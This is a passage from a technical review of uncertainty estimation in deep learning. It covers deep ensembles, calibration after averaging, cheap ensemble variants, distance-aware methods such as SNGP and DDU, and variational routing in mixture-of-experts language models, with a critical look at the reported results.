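Larger random changes to one network would increase the disagreement but reduce accuracy. If a network is right 90% of the time on ten classes, replacing 5% of its answers with random other classes gives a copy that disagrees with it on 5% of inputs and is 4.4 percentage points less accurate. Two separately trained networks with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would disagree on 19% of inputs without any loss of accuracy. Real ensembles disagree less than that, but they had a better trade-off between accuracy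 and disagreement than any of the methods that sample around one solution.

### What five networks cost

An ensemble of five networks takes five training runs, five times the storage and five passes per query. The networks do not depend on each other, so a team with enough hardware can train and query all five at once in the time one takes, though the total computation is still five times as large. For a language model with 7 billion parameters in 16-bit precision, the weights alone grow from 14 GB to 70 GB.

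Distillation reduces the computation needed per query by training a single network to imitate the ensemble. If that network learns only the average prediction, it does not capture the disagreement between members.

### Would one larger network do as well?

An ensemble predicts better than its individual members, so comparing it with one of them favours the ensemble. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) instead compared ensembles with larger single networks in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*

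They measured uncertainty with U(p) = 1 − Σ_i p_i², which is zero when one class has all the probability. Like entropy, it splits into a part for disagreement and a part for the members' own uncertainty:

U(p̄) = Var + (1/M) Σ_m U(p_m)

Var is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. If one member gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, then U of the average is 0.50. Of this, 0.32 comes from disagreement between the members and 0.18 from the members' own uncertainty.

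The same variance, which measures how much the members disagree, also equals the improvement in Brier score from averaging their predictions. Summed over both classes, the Brier scores of these two members are 0.02 and 1.62, whichever class is correct, with a mean of 0.82. The average prediction scores 0.50, which is better by exactly 0.32. A larger network might improve the score as much.

The evidence supports this for images that differ moderately from the training data. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set with the same classes. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images, with a correlation between the two improvements of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

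Abe and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between members indicates a shift that their individual uncertainties do not. Disagreement was higher on shifted images, as others had found, but shifted and familiar images with the same average member uncertainty produced almost the same disagreement. In a simpler model that allowed exact Bayesian inference, the variance was higher on shifted data in such a comparison. They therefore advise against treating the members as samples from the true posterior, or their disagreement as a clean measure of epistemic uncertainty.

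Accuracy under shift followed the same pattern. Across 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models, a single network's accuracy on the original test set largely predicted its accuracy on shifted data. Ensembles, including those that mixed architectures, followed the same trend as single networks, so they were more accurate on shifted data because they were more accurate on the original test set.

The shifted datasets in these experiments all contain the classes the networks were trained on, so the results are weaker evidence about inputs from entirely new classes, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. A larger network also has to be designed and tuned before it matches an ensemble, which Abe and colleagues concede is not always straightforward. Training the existing network four more times avoids this work.

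### When disagreement collapses

Larger members could make disagreement less useful as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the probability assigned to a class has a variance of 0.04 across separately trained networks. If each member of a new ensemble is the average of ten such networks, the variance between members falls to 0.004. Measured epistemic uncertainty is therefore ten times smaller, even though the training data are the same and leave just as much undetermined.

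A single very wide network may behave like an average of many smaller ones. If so, disagreement between such networks would fall as they grow, even on inputs for which the training data leave the correct prediction uncertain. Andreas Kirsch has called this epistemic uncertainty collapse. The averaging argument is arithmetic, but how closely a given large network resembles such an average has to be tested empirically.

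### Comparing methods at their best temperature

An ensemble could outperform a single network partly because it is less confident, and temperature scaling can also lower confidence by fitting just one number. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) controlled for this in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* by comparing the log loss of all methods at their best temperatures.

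After temperature scaling, several Bayesian methods lost most of their lead over a single network. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the log loss was 0.150 for a single network, 0.144 for ten samples from variational inference and 0.153 for ten samples from a Laplace approximation. Ten separately trained networks reached 0.112, about a quarter lower than the single network, and temperature scaling cannot explain this reduction.

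Ashukha and colleagues also object to comparing methods by how well their uncertainty separates right from wrong answers, which is what AUROC measures. Each model makes different errors, so each AUROC is computed on a different set of right and wrong answers. If an ensemble corrects the errors that are easy to detect, only the harder ones remain, and its AUROC can fall even though its predictions have improved.

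Test-time augmentation, a simple alternative to deep ensembles, runs one network on several randomly cropped or mirrored versions of an image and averages the results. On ImageNet, at the best temperature, it came surprisingly close to matching a deep ensemble with the same number of passes. With five passes, it needs only a fifth of the training. The two methods can also be combined by giving each member of an ensemble a different crop.

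### Snapshots, SWAG and BatchEnsemble

Cheaper ensembles save training or storage by letting their members share something.

The members of a snapshot ensemble all come from a single training run. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, repeatedly starts high, falls almost to zero and jumps back up. A copy of the weights is saved at the end of each cycle, when the network has settled. The jump is meant to push the network into a new region before it settles again. In Ashukha and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, a cycle took 40 epochs, while training a separate network took 300 or 400.

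SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) draws all its networks from one region of weight space. After normal training, the optimiser keeps running at a constant learning rate, and SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights it passes through. Each query then uses several sets of weights drawn from that Gaussian. Ashukha and colleagues used a covariance matrix of rank 20, which requires storing twenty vectors, each as long as the full list of weights. SWAG takes less time than training several networks separately, but it can therefore need more storage than five networks.

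BatchEnsemble shares the weights themselves. Every layer has one common matrix W, and member m uses

W_m = W ∘ (r_m s_mᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies matching entries and r_m and s_m are two vectors that belong to that member. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, each member adds 2,000 numbers to the shared million, so five members take 1% more storage. Each member still has to process the query, although the hardware can handle all five in one batch.

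To compare such methods, Ashukha and colleagues count how many separately trained networks it takes to match each one's log loss at the best temperature. These are the results on CIFAR-100:

| Method | VGG16, 10 samples | VGG16, 100 samples | ResNet-110, 10 samples | ResNet-110, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | 5.4 | 26.8 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| SWAG | 3.4 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Variational inference | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
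| Laplace approximation | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.0 | 1.1 | – | – |

A hundred dropout passes on VGG16 perform about as well as one ordinary network. SWAG does better but levels off, as expected of a method that stays in one region. Snapshots keep improving with more samples, though by much more on VGG16 than on ResNet-110.

Ten VGG16 snapshots take 400 epochs to train, the same as one ordinary network, and match an ensemble of more than five separately trained networks. On average, snapshot-type methods reached the same quality as deep ensembles with two to five times less training, but they need more passes per query, up to 25 times as many. Those extra passes would quickly use up the saved training time in a service that answers millions of queries, but might never do so for a research group that runs its model on one test set.

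The comparison leaves out BatchEnsemble. Its members share almost all their weights, and the ordinary training loss does not reward them for differing, so they may end up as nearly the same function. Averaging them would then change almost nothing. A user can check for this with little computation by counting how often the members disagree on held-out data. When Abe and colleagues tested BatchEnsemble, its accuracy under shift was no better than expected from its accuracy on familiar images, as with the other ensembles.

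### Calibrated members, underconfident average

Averaging well-calibrated networks usually gives a badly calibrated ensemble. Suppose two networks answer yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally common. Each network uses independent evidence, assigns "yes" a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, and is perfectly calibrated.

| Predictions | Share of questions | Average | Actual frequency of "yes" |
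|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 34% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 32% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 34% | 0.20 | 0.06 |

When both networks favour "yes", their evidence adds up and the answer is "yes" 94% of the time. The average of their probabilities is still 0.8, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove a general version. For two classes, they define a score DC as the Brier score minus the average of p(1 − p), the Brier score one would expect if the stated probabilities were correct. DC is positive for overconfident predictions, negative for underconfident ones and zero for calibrated ones. Averaging K members gives

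DC(p̄) = (1/K) Σ_k DC(p_k) − 2V

where V is the variance between the members' predictions, averaged over the inputs. If every member is calibrated, the sum is zero and the ensemble is underconfident as soon as any two members differ. In the example, V is 0.32 × 0.09 = 0.029, so DC is −0.058.

Averaging improves calibration only when the members are overconfident to begin with, as networks in early ensemble studies usually were. Rahaman and Thiery show both cases with networks trained on CIFAR-100:

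| Predictions | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8 | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Their ensemble | 78.4 | 5.9 | 0.78 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of those | 78.4 | 13.2 | 0.86 |
| Ensemble first, then one temperature | 78.4 | 3.4 | 0.77 |

Calibrating the members before averaging their predictions more than doubles the ensemble's ECE. Pool-then-calibrate avoids this by averaging first and then fitting one temperature to the result. In the reported experiments, the best temperature was always below 1 because the averaged predictions were underconfident.

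Temperature scaling reduces the ensemble's lead in log loss from 0.39 to 0.30. It reverses the lead in ECE, where a scaled single network does better than the scaled ensemble. A team that wants only a low ECE therefore has no reason to train five networks. But the ensemble classifies 7.6% more of the images correctly, and temperature scaling cannot match this because it doesn't change which class a network predicts.

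The problem is worse with training methods that lower confidence. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, so a training example may be 70% cat and 30% dog. On a small CIFAR-10 training set, one network trained this way had an ECE of 7.3%, while an ensemble of fifteen had 13.9%. Fitting a temperature after averaging reduced the ensemble's ECE to 3.2%.

The same mismatch affects any setting tuned on single networks and then used in an ensemble. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) studies it for temperature, early stopping and weight decay on image, graph, tabular and text classification. Members that overfit slightly may be worse individually but make more varied errors, so the best stopping point for one network can be too early for the ensemble.

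Tuning for the ensemble's loss generally matched or improved on tuning each member separately, although the size of the effect varied a lot between tasks. The benefits were clearest for temperature and early stopping, which also take little compute to tune jointly because this only requires averaging the members' predictions on the validation set. Tuning weight decay jointly mainly affected calibration and requires training a whole ensemble for every candidate value.

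Fredsgaard and Schmidt scaled all members' logits by one shared temperature before averaging, choosing the temperature that minimized the loss of the averaged prediction. This performed about as well as pool-then-calibrate. However, it can change the predicted class, because the temperature affects how much each member influences the average.

Joint tuning needs validation examples that none of the members being tested has trained on. Holding out the same examples from every member provides these, but then no network learns from them. If each member has a separate held-out set, the ensemble as a whole trains on all the data and its members vary more, but they share no held-out examples on which to test the ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt propose partially overlapping held-out sets as a compromise.

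### Ensembles that share a pretrained model

Pretraining a large language model five times is rarely affordable, so language-model ensembles usually train several low-rank adapters on one pretrained model. Five adapters take little storage compared with the frozen model, but each query still needs five forward passes.

Ensemble members built by adding adapters to the same pretrained model have much more in common than networks trained from scratch. They start with the same knowledge and gaps, and only the adapters' initial random values differ. If the model learned a false date in pretraining, five adapters trained without the correct date will probably all produce the false one, and their disagreement will be close to zero.

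The measured gains are correspondingly small. In the previous section's retuned tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, even an ensemble of nine adapters did slightly worse than BLoB's single distribution. At 32 billion parameters, however, an ensemble of three was the best calibrated on most of the datasets.

Dold and colleagues found that independently trained adapters end up in separate regions of adapter space. The loss rises along a straight line between two of them, just as it does between networks trained from scratch. When the researchers kept the adapters fixed and trained a curve to connect them, the loss stayed low along the curve. Although the regions are separate, averaging over them brings little improvement.

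They increased the variety by adding a loss term that rewards different predictions at distant points on the curve. Together with noise on the weights during training, this raised the mutual information of the predictions without making them worse. Higher mutual information is useful only if it is concentrated on questions the model gets wrong, but rewarding disagreement can also raise it on questions the model gets right. Dold and colleagues chose the 7-billion-parameter model partly because larger models already answer these test questions confidently, which leaves little epistemic uncertainty for fine-tuning to capture.

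## Variational routing and distance-aware features: uncertainty built into the network

The members of an ensemble can all be confident about an input unlike anything in their training data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two moon-shaped clouds of points, one per class. An ensemble of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout were uncertain near the boundary between the classes and confident elsewhere, even far from every training point.

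This happens because the last layer multiplies the network's features h(x) by a weight vector for each class. Doubling the features doubles the logits, so a logit gap of 3 becomes 6 and the confidence rises from 0.95 to 0.998. Confidence therefore depends on the distance from the class boundary, regardless of the distance from the data.

Liu and colleagues prove that assigning equal probabilities to all classes minimises the worst-case loss for inputs about which the training data provide no information. With K classes, any other forecast gives some class less than 1/K, and the log loss exceeds log K if that class is the right one. This rule is cautious, since a network trained on trucks can reasonably favour "truck" for a pickup that was not in its training data.

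### Keeping foreign inputs apart

A network that lowers its confidence with distance needs features that preserve distance. Ordinary training does not ensure this. If a cat-and-dog network looks only at ears and fur, it may give a bird nearly the same features as a cat, and no output layer can then tell them apart. This failure is known as feature collapse. To prevent it, distances between features should stay roughly proportional to distances between inputs:

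L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. Residual networks, whose blocks compute x + g(x), satisfy both under one condition:

1. Suppose g changes by at most α times as much as its input, with α below 1.
2. The outputs of a block for x and x′ differ by (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′)). By the triangle inequality, the length of this difference is between (1 − α) and (1 + α) times the original distance.
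3. After m blocks, the limits are (1 − α)^m and (1 + α)^m.

With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the distance may shrink to a thousandth or grow 58-fold, so the guarantee is loose for deep networks.

Spectral normalisation controls α. At every training step it estimates the most that a weight matrix can stretch any vector, and scales the matrix down if this exceeds a limit c. Liu and colleagues tune c on validation data because a strict limit restricts what the network can learn, but the proof gives no useful lower bound once c is 1 or more. Most networks also compress their inputs into fewer dimensions, which makes it impossible to preserve distances exactly. The theory therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that a given network keeps foreign inputs apart, which has to be tested experimentally.

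### A Gaussian process as the last layer

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, which combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process output layer. The Gaussian process measures the similarity between feature vectors h and h′ with the kernel k = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart.

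A single training example shows the effect. If its logit is 4 and there is no noise, the process predicts a logit with mean μ = 4k and variance s² = 1 − k² elsewhere. The confidence then follows from σ(μ/√(1 + πs²/8)), the formula for averaging over uncertain logits that the Laplace approximation also uses.

| Distance in feature space | Logit | Variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
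| 0.5 | 3.53 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 2.43 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Most of the fall comes from the logit, which returns to zero away from the data. The variance lowers the confidence a little further.

An exact Gaussian process would have to invert a matrix with one row per training example. SNGP approximates the kernel with 1,024 random cosine features φ(x) and trains only the weights that combine them. During the last epoch it accumulates the matrix for a Laplace approximation over those weights:

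Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ

This is the two-class version, where p_i is the predicted probability for training example i and τ sets the strength of the prior. The variance for a new input is φᵀΣφ, and computing it takes about a million multiplications in addition to one forward pass.

SNGP has another parameter that scales the variance and therefore acts much like a temperature. Liu and colleagues fit it to held-out data by minimising the log loss. This step is a small post-hoc calibration, and in a comparison with an unscaled network its effect is wrongly attributed to the distance-aware features.

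### DDU: a density fitted afterwards

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether the special output layer is necessary. Their method, DDU, keeps the ordinary softmax:

1. Train a residual network with spectral normalisation.
2. Pass the training data through it once more, and compute the mean and covariance of the feature vectors z in each class.
3. For a new input, compute the density q(z) = Σ_y q(z | y) q(y), where each q(z | y) is a Gaussian. A low density indicates epistemic uncertainty.
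4. If the density is high, use the entropy of the softmax as the aleatoric uncertainty.

Temperature scaling can correct the softmax without affecting the density. DUQ, an earlier single-pass method, has only one score, based on the kernel distance between an input's features and each class centre (*probly*, 2026). Mukhoti and colleagues object that an ambiguous input halfway between two centres is far from both, so it looks like an out-of-distribution input.

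They also give a reason not to rely on softmax entropy alone. Suppose an ensemble assigns two inputs the same total entropy, but its members disagree more about the first. The first input then has higher mutual information, so the members' mean entropy must be lower for it than for the second. At least one member is therefore more certain about the first input, even though that input has higher epistemic uncertainty. Someone with a single network cannot tell whether it is that member.

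Having two scores is useful in active learning. Mukhoti and colleagues used uncertainty scores to select handwritten digits for labelling from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled examples, while selection by softmax entropy never raised accuracy much above 50%. When the pool held only clear digits, DDU needed 160 examples to reach 90% accuracy, softmax entropy needed 245, and the mutual information of a three-network ensemble needed 155.

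### How well single-pass methods work

For networks trained on CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues measured how well each score separates familiar images from three foreign collections. The figures are AUROCs.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
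| Ensemble of 5, entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU roughly matches the ensemble with one network and one pass. Gillis and Trappenberg also rate distance-aware single-pass methods among the best for detecting foreign inputs, although they treat deep ensembles as the overall standard. But the ranking depends on who runs the test. In Liu and colleagues' test on house numbers, SNGP scored 0.960, an ensemble of ten scored 0.947, and a version of SNGP without spectral normalisation scored 0.964. On this task, each group's method beat the competing single-pass methods that the group tested, so differences of a few points may reflect tuning.

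Liu and colleagues also removed each of SNGP's two components in turn. CLINC contains requests to a dialogue system with 150 services, and the last column shows how well a BERT model recognises requests that none of the services can handle.

| Model | CIFAR-10, ECE | ImageNet, ECE | CLINC, ECE | CLINC, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.027 | 0.079 | 0.037 | 0.922 |
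| Gaussian process only | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.075 | 0.941 |
| SNGP | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.964 |

The Gaussian process layer accounts for nearly all the improvement on images, where residual connections may already preserve enough distance without spectral normalisation. On CLINC, neither the Gaussian process layer nor spectral normalisation works well alone.

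SNGP's calibration advantage on images largely disappears once the ordinary network uses a fitted temperature. In Mukhoti and colleagues' tests, the temperature-scaled softmax had an ECE of 0.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.8% for SNGP, and 4.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.3% for SNGP. On text, SNGP still had a much lower ECE than temperature scaling in the BERT comparison that included UAT-LITE.

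A single pass also doesn't provide the accuracy gain of an ensemble. On ImageNet, the ensemble of ten classified 77.9% of the images correctly, with a log loss of 0.86, while SNGP classified 76.1% correctly, with a log loss of 0.93.

DDU performs worse on harder out-of-distribution images and with other architectures. On ImageNet-O, which contains objects from outside ImageNet's thousand classes, its AUROC was 0.59 with a ResNet-50 and 0.63 with a wider version. Both scores beat three-network ensembles but are not far above chance. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU reached 0.52 while the ensemble's mutual information reached 0.57, as expected if the features collapse.

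The density also becomes hard to manage with many classes. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the covariance matrices for a thousand classes contain about 2.1 billion distinct entries, roughly 80 times the number of weights in the network. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, too few to determine such a matrix without regularisation.

### Routing in a mixture of experts

Many large language models make an internal decision that is much smaller than a feature vector. A mixture-of-experts layer contains N separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks K of them for each token. If u is the token's hidden state and W_r holds the router's weights, then

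l = uW_r,  p = softmax(l),  y = Σ_{i in top K} p_i E_i(u)

where E_i(u) is the output of expert i. Only the chosen experts run, so a model can have many more parameters than it uses for any one token. Granite, a 3-billion-parameter model from IBM, has 40 experts per layer and uses 8.

Because the router keeps only the top K experts, a small change to the token can swap one expert for another when the eighth and ninth scores nearly tie. Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, tested this by adding noise to the inputs of Granite's layers. At the highest noise level in their main comparison, only about five of the eight experts stayed the same. That noise was larger than they suggest. Its standard deviation in each of 1,536 coordinates was 1% of an average token vector's length, so the whole noise vector was about 39% as long as an average token vector.

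### Modelling the scores instead of the weights

Li and Wicker's method, VMoER, treats the routing scores l as random. Li and Wicker argue that putting a distribution over the router weights W_r, as the Bayesian adapters do for their own weights, would be less direct. A prior over weights affects the decision only after multiplication by u, which makes it hard to choose a prior that gives sensible routing. One Granite router has 61,440 weights but produces 40 scores per token, so there are also far fewer scores to model. Modelling the selection itself would be even more direct, but there are 77 million ways to choose 8 experts from 40, and the output also depends on the probabilities p.

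A small added network reads u and predicts a Gaussian over the scores:

q(l | u) = N(l_det + Δμ(u), L(u)L(u)ᵀ)

Here l_det contains the ordinary scores, Δμ is a learned correction, and L is a triangular matrix that describes the noise. In the full-covariance version, the noise can be correlated between experts. Training maximises

E_q[log p(y | l, u)] − β · KL(q ‖ N(l_det, I))

The first term rewards correct answers under noisy routing. The second keeps the scores close to the ordinary router's and has a closed form:

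KL = ½ (‖Δμ‖² + ‖L‖² − 2 Σ_i log L_ii − N)

where ‖L‖² is the sum of the squared entries of L. It is zero when Δμ = 0 and every score has independent noise with standard deviation 1. For a single score, reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 costs 0.32 and reducing it to 0.1 costs 1.81, so the noise does not simply vanish.

A drawback of this choice is that the training objective does not determine VMoER's spread on unfamiliar tokens. A posterior over weights should narrow as data accumulate, but VMoER's spread is the output of a network trained on familiar tokens. Whether it measures epistemic uncertainty therefore has to be tested empirically.

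At inference, VMoER draws 35 sets of scores, applies the softmax to each, averages the probabilities and then picks the top K experts. These experts run only once, which keeps compute low. Unlike an ensemble, VMoER doesn't average several answers, so any improvement in the final probabilities has to come from better routing.

A version that needs less compute learns a temperature T(u) for each token and samples K experts from softmax(l_det/T(u)). Its prior is uniform over the experts. Since KL(q ‖ uniform) = log N − H(q), staying close to that prior keeps the routing entropy high. In practice, Li and Wicker penalise −log T because the gradients of the entropy can be unstable. They report that the temperature can still collapse without careful initialisation.

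### Results on OpenBookQA

Li and Wicker fine-tuned Granite on the science questions of OpenBookQA and tested it on 500 others. The results are averages over five runs.

| Router | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.746 | 1.38 | 0.252 | – |
| One fixed routing temperature | 0.716 | 0.773 | 0.107 | – |
| Dropout on the router | 0.734 | 0.650 | 0.037 | 2.32% |
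| VMoER, independent noise | 0.742 | 0.654 | 0.026 | 0.77% |
| VMoER, full covariance | 0.740 | 0.652 | 0.015 | 1.07% |
| VMoER, learned temperature | 0.736 | 0.667 | 0.052 | 0.67% |

The full-covariance version cuts the ordinary router's ECE by 94% for about 1% more computation. Its lead over router dropout is much less certain. Dropout's ECE had a standard deviation of 0.028 across runs, and dropout had a slightly better log loss. With 500 questions split equally among five bins, even a perfectly calibrated model of this accuracy would show an ECE of about 0.03 by chance.

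The results on the larger models are better evidence for VMoER. With settings tuned only on Granite, its full-covariance version had a log loss of 0.69 on Qwen-MoE and 0.45 on DeepSeek-MoE, compared with 0.98 and 0.73 for router dropout.

The table does not compare VMoER with ordinary temperature scaling. Li and Wicker's fixed-temperature baseline, "Temp-Scale", changes the router's temperature and samples the experts, which lowers accuracy by three points. The ordinary model averaged close to 100% confidence at 75% accuracy, and a single output temperature often removes much of that kind of overconfidence.

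The models also differ in training, since the ordinary model trained for three epochs and the variational networks then trained on top of it for up to ten more, with early stopping based on validation log loss. Some of the improvement could come from the learned correction Δμ or the stopping rule. Training Δμ without noise would separate these effects.

Results on other datasets raise further doubts. On the medical questions of MedMCQA, full covariance lowered Granite's accuracy from 55.0% to 49.4%, and router dropout did the same. On ARC-Challenge, the reported accuracy of 0.880, ECE of 0.012 and log loss of 0.122 cannot all describe the same predictions. Each wrong answer has a log loss of at least 0.69, because the correct option's probability is at most one half, and an ECE of 0.012 limits the average confidence to 0.892. With 12% of answers wrong, these limits imply an average log loss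 of at least 0.13.

The method's results also depend on which layers it modifies. Li and Wicker changed the 10 of Granite's 32 layers whose routing was most sensitive to noise. Changing the last 10 instead gave an ECE of 0.104, and changing the first 10 gave 0.242, hardly better than the ordinary router. Anyone applying VMoER to another model would probably have to repeat the sensitivity test.

### Detecting unfamiliar questions

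Li and Wicker then tested whether the routing uncertainty of a model trained on OpenBookQA separates those questions from questions in other collections. For Granite, the AUROCs were:

| Router and score | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Medicine | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, routing entropy | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 | 0.652 |
| Dropout, variance of scores | 0.610 | 0.677 | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.717 |
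| Full covariance, predicted variance | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 | 0.749 |
| Learned temperature, routing entropy | 0.621 | 0.693 | 0.834 | 0.824 | 0.743 |
| Learned temperature, temperature alone | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.512 | 0.523 | 0.509 |

The predicted variance rises on medicine and law, which partly answers the objection about unfamiliar tokens. It does not help with ARC-Easy, whose school science questions resemble the training data. The learned temperature alone is no better than chance, but the entropy of the routing probabilities it produces works nearly as well as the variance.

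Li and Wicker credit the full-covariance result to correlations between experts. But their score is the trace of the covariance matrix, which adds up the variances and ignores the correlations. The version with independent noise reached an average of 0.737, so modelling correlations added little. They also conclude that the internal variance beats predictive entropy, but they compared it with the router's entropy and left out the entropy of the model's answers, which requires no extra computation.

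### Randomness in attention and feed-forward layers

Bayesian attention puts the distribution in the transformer's attention mechanism. Li and Wicker describe earlier methods that model attention with Gaussian processes or add noise to the attention weights during training and inference. These methods model uncertainty in how a token gathers information from other tokens, whereas VMoER models uncertainty in which expert processes the token afterwards.

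*Meta-Attention* (Ferrari, 2026) applies Bayesian routing to attention. For each token, a small network predicts a distribution over the shares given to full attention, a linear approximation and attention to nearby tokens only. The prior favours the last two, which need less computation. In a two-layer, character-level language model, the learned shares would require 25.1% of the computation of full attention, against 59.3% without the prior, but perplexity (the exponential of the log loss per token) was 6.3% worse. The saving is a projection, because the tested model still ran all three kinds of attention for every token. The experiment is evidence that a prior can steer computation, but it doesn't show that routing uncertainty predicts errors.

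*Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (Ruffenach, 2026) instead makes the feed-forward units random. Each unit predicts a Gaussian from its input, samples a latent value z from that Gaussian and turns z into an activation. The training loss adds a KL penalty between the Gaussian and the unit's own prior, which depends on the unit's recent latent values. Another term keeps the size of the latent values within a target range.

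Ruffenach trained a three-layer model on about 20,000 pairs of writing prompts and stories, and compared it with the same architecture without random units.

| Model | Perplexity | Next-token accuracy | Log loss, averaged over samples | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 119.0 | 22.6% | 4.81 | 0.035 |
| Variational | 105.3 | 24.0% | 4.67 | 0.051 |

The variational model predicted better but had a higher calibration error. In a smaller test with 2,000 examples, its calibration error was lower (0.044 against 0.060), so the effect on calibration is unclear. The better predictions may come from regularisation, since the deterministic model performed best after three epochs and then overfitted, while the variational model kept improving through all five. A comparison with ordinary dropout would show whether learned noise has any advantage over simpler noise.

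The second and third variational layers also went almost unused. The KL divergence between their units' Gaussians and the priors was about 0.00001, compared with 0.19 in the first layer. A divergence this small means the latent values hardly depend on the current input, a failure known as posterior collapse. The KL penalty encourages collapse because it is zero when a unit's Gaussian equals its prior. In another pair of runs, the second layer stayed active in one and collapsed in the other, and the collapsed model had slightly better perplexity (112.4 against 114.1).

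Repeated passes through the variational model produced mutual information of 0.14 nats, while the deterministic model has none by construction. Ruffenach treats this as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, but random units make the passes differ whether or not the model has any. The disagreement would be useful only if it were larger on the tokens that the model predicts wrongly.

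## Training a model to output the right probability

Ensembles, dropout and random routing estimate uncertainty by comparing several predictions or by adding random components. Another approach is to change the training objective so that a model's single prediction gives the right probability. This means using a different loss for a classifier, and it can mean rewarding a language model for stating an accurate confidence.

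### Label smoothing and focal loss

The ordinary log loss, −log p for the correct class, keeps falling until p reaches 100%. With K classes and a smoothing constant ε, label smoothing changes the correct class's target from 1 to 1 − ε + ε/K and each other class's target from 0 to ε/K. With two classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. A logit gap of 2.9 then minimises the loss on a training example, and a larger gap increases it.

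Focal loss keeps the target but gives less weight to easy examples:

L = −(1 − p)^γ log p

With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.5 counts a quarter as much as under the log loss, and one with p = 0.9 counts a hundredth as much, so raising a confidence that is already high reduces the loss very little.

Neither loss is a proper score. If an answer is right 90% of the time, the loss is lowest at an output of 0.86 with this label smoothing and about 0.69 with this focal loss. This bias can offset the overconfidence of a network that has overfitted its training set, but the two errors need not cancel exactly.

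Singh and colleagues point out that if a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Lowering every confidence therefore reduces ECE, even if wrong answers become harder to tell from right ones. They trained image classifiers with each loss to see whether this happens. Each table cell gives ECE in percent, then the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers.

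| Test data and network | Log loss | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 4.8 / 0.909 | 3.9 / 0.760 | 3.5 / 0.845 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 8.5 / 0.871 | 8.2 / 0.814 | 3.1 / 0.866 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.4 / 0.868 | 5.9 / 0.851 | 8.2 / 0.852 |
| ImageNet-v2, same ResNet-50 | 8.1 / 0.850 | 3.6 / 0.837 | 4.8 / 0.831 |

On CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered ECE by one point but also lowered AUROC by fifteen. The smoothed network was almost exactly as accurate as the ordinary one, so a different set of errors can hardly explain such a drop. Label smoothing probably pulls all predictions towards the same confidence, which makes right and wrong ones harder to separate. AUROC is not the same as refinement error, though. The smoothed network had a slightly better Brier score than the ordinary one, so the full set of probabilities may have lost less information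 than the top probability alone.

On ImageNet, both losses made calibration worse. The ordinary network classified only 78% of its training images correctly, compared with over 99% on CIFAR, so it had less overconfidence to remove. Both losses improved ECE on ImageNet-v2, a newly collected test set on which accuracy was about 12 points lower. This was because the networks' confidence, which was too low for the original images, happened to be closer to their accuracy on the harder ones, not because the networks had detected the shift.

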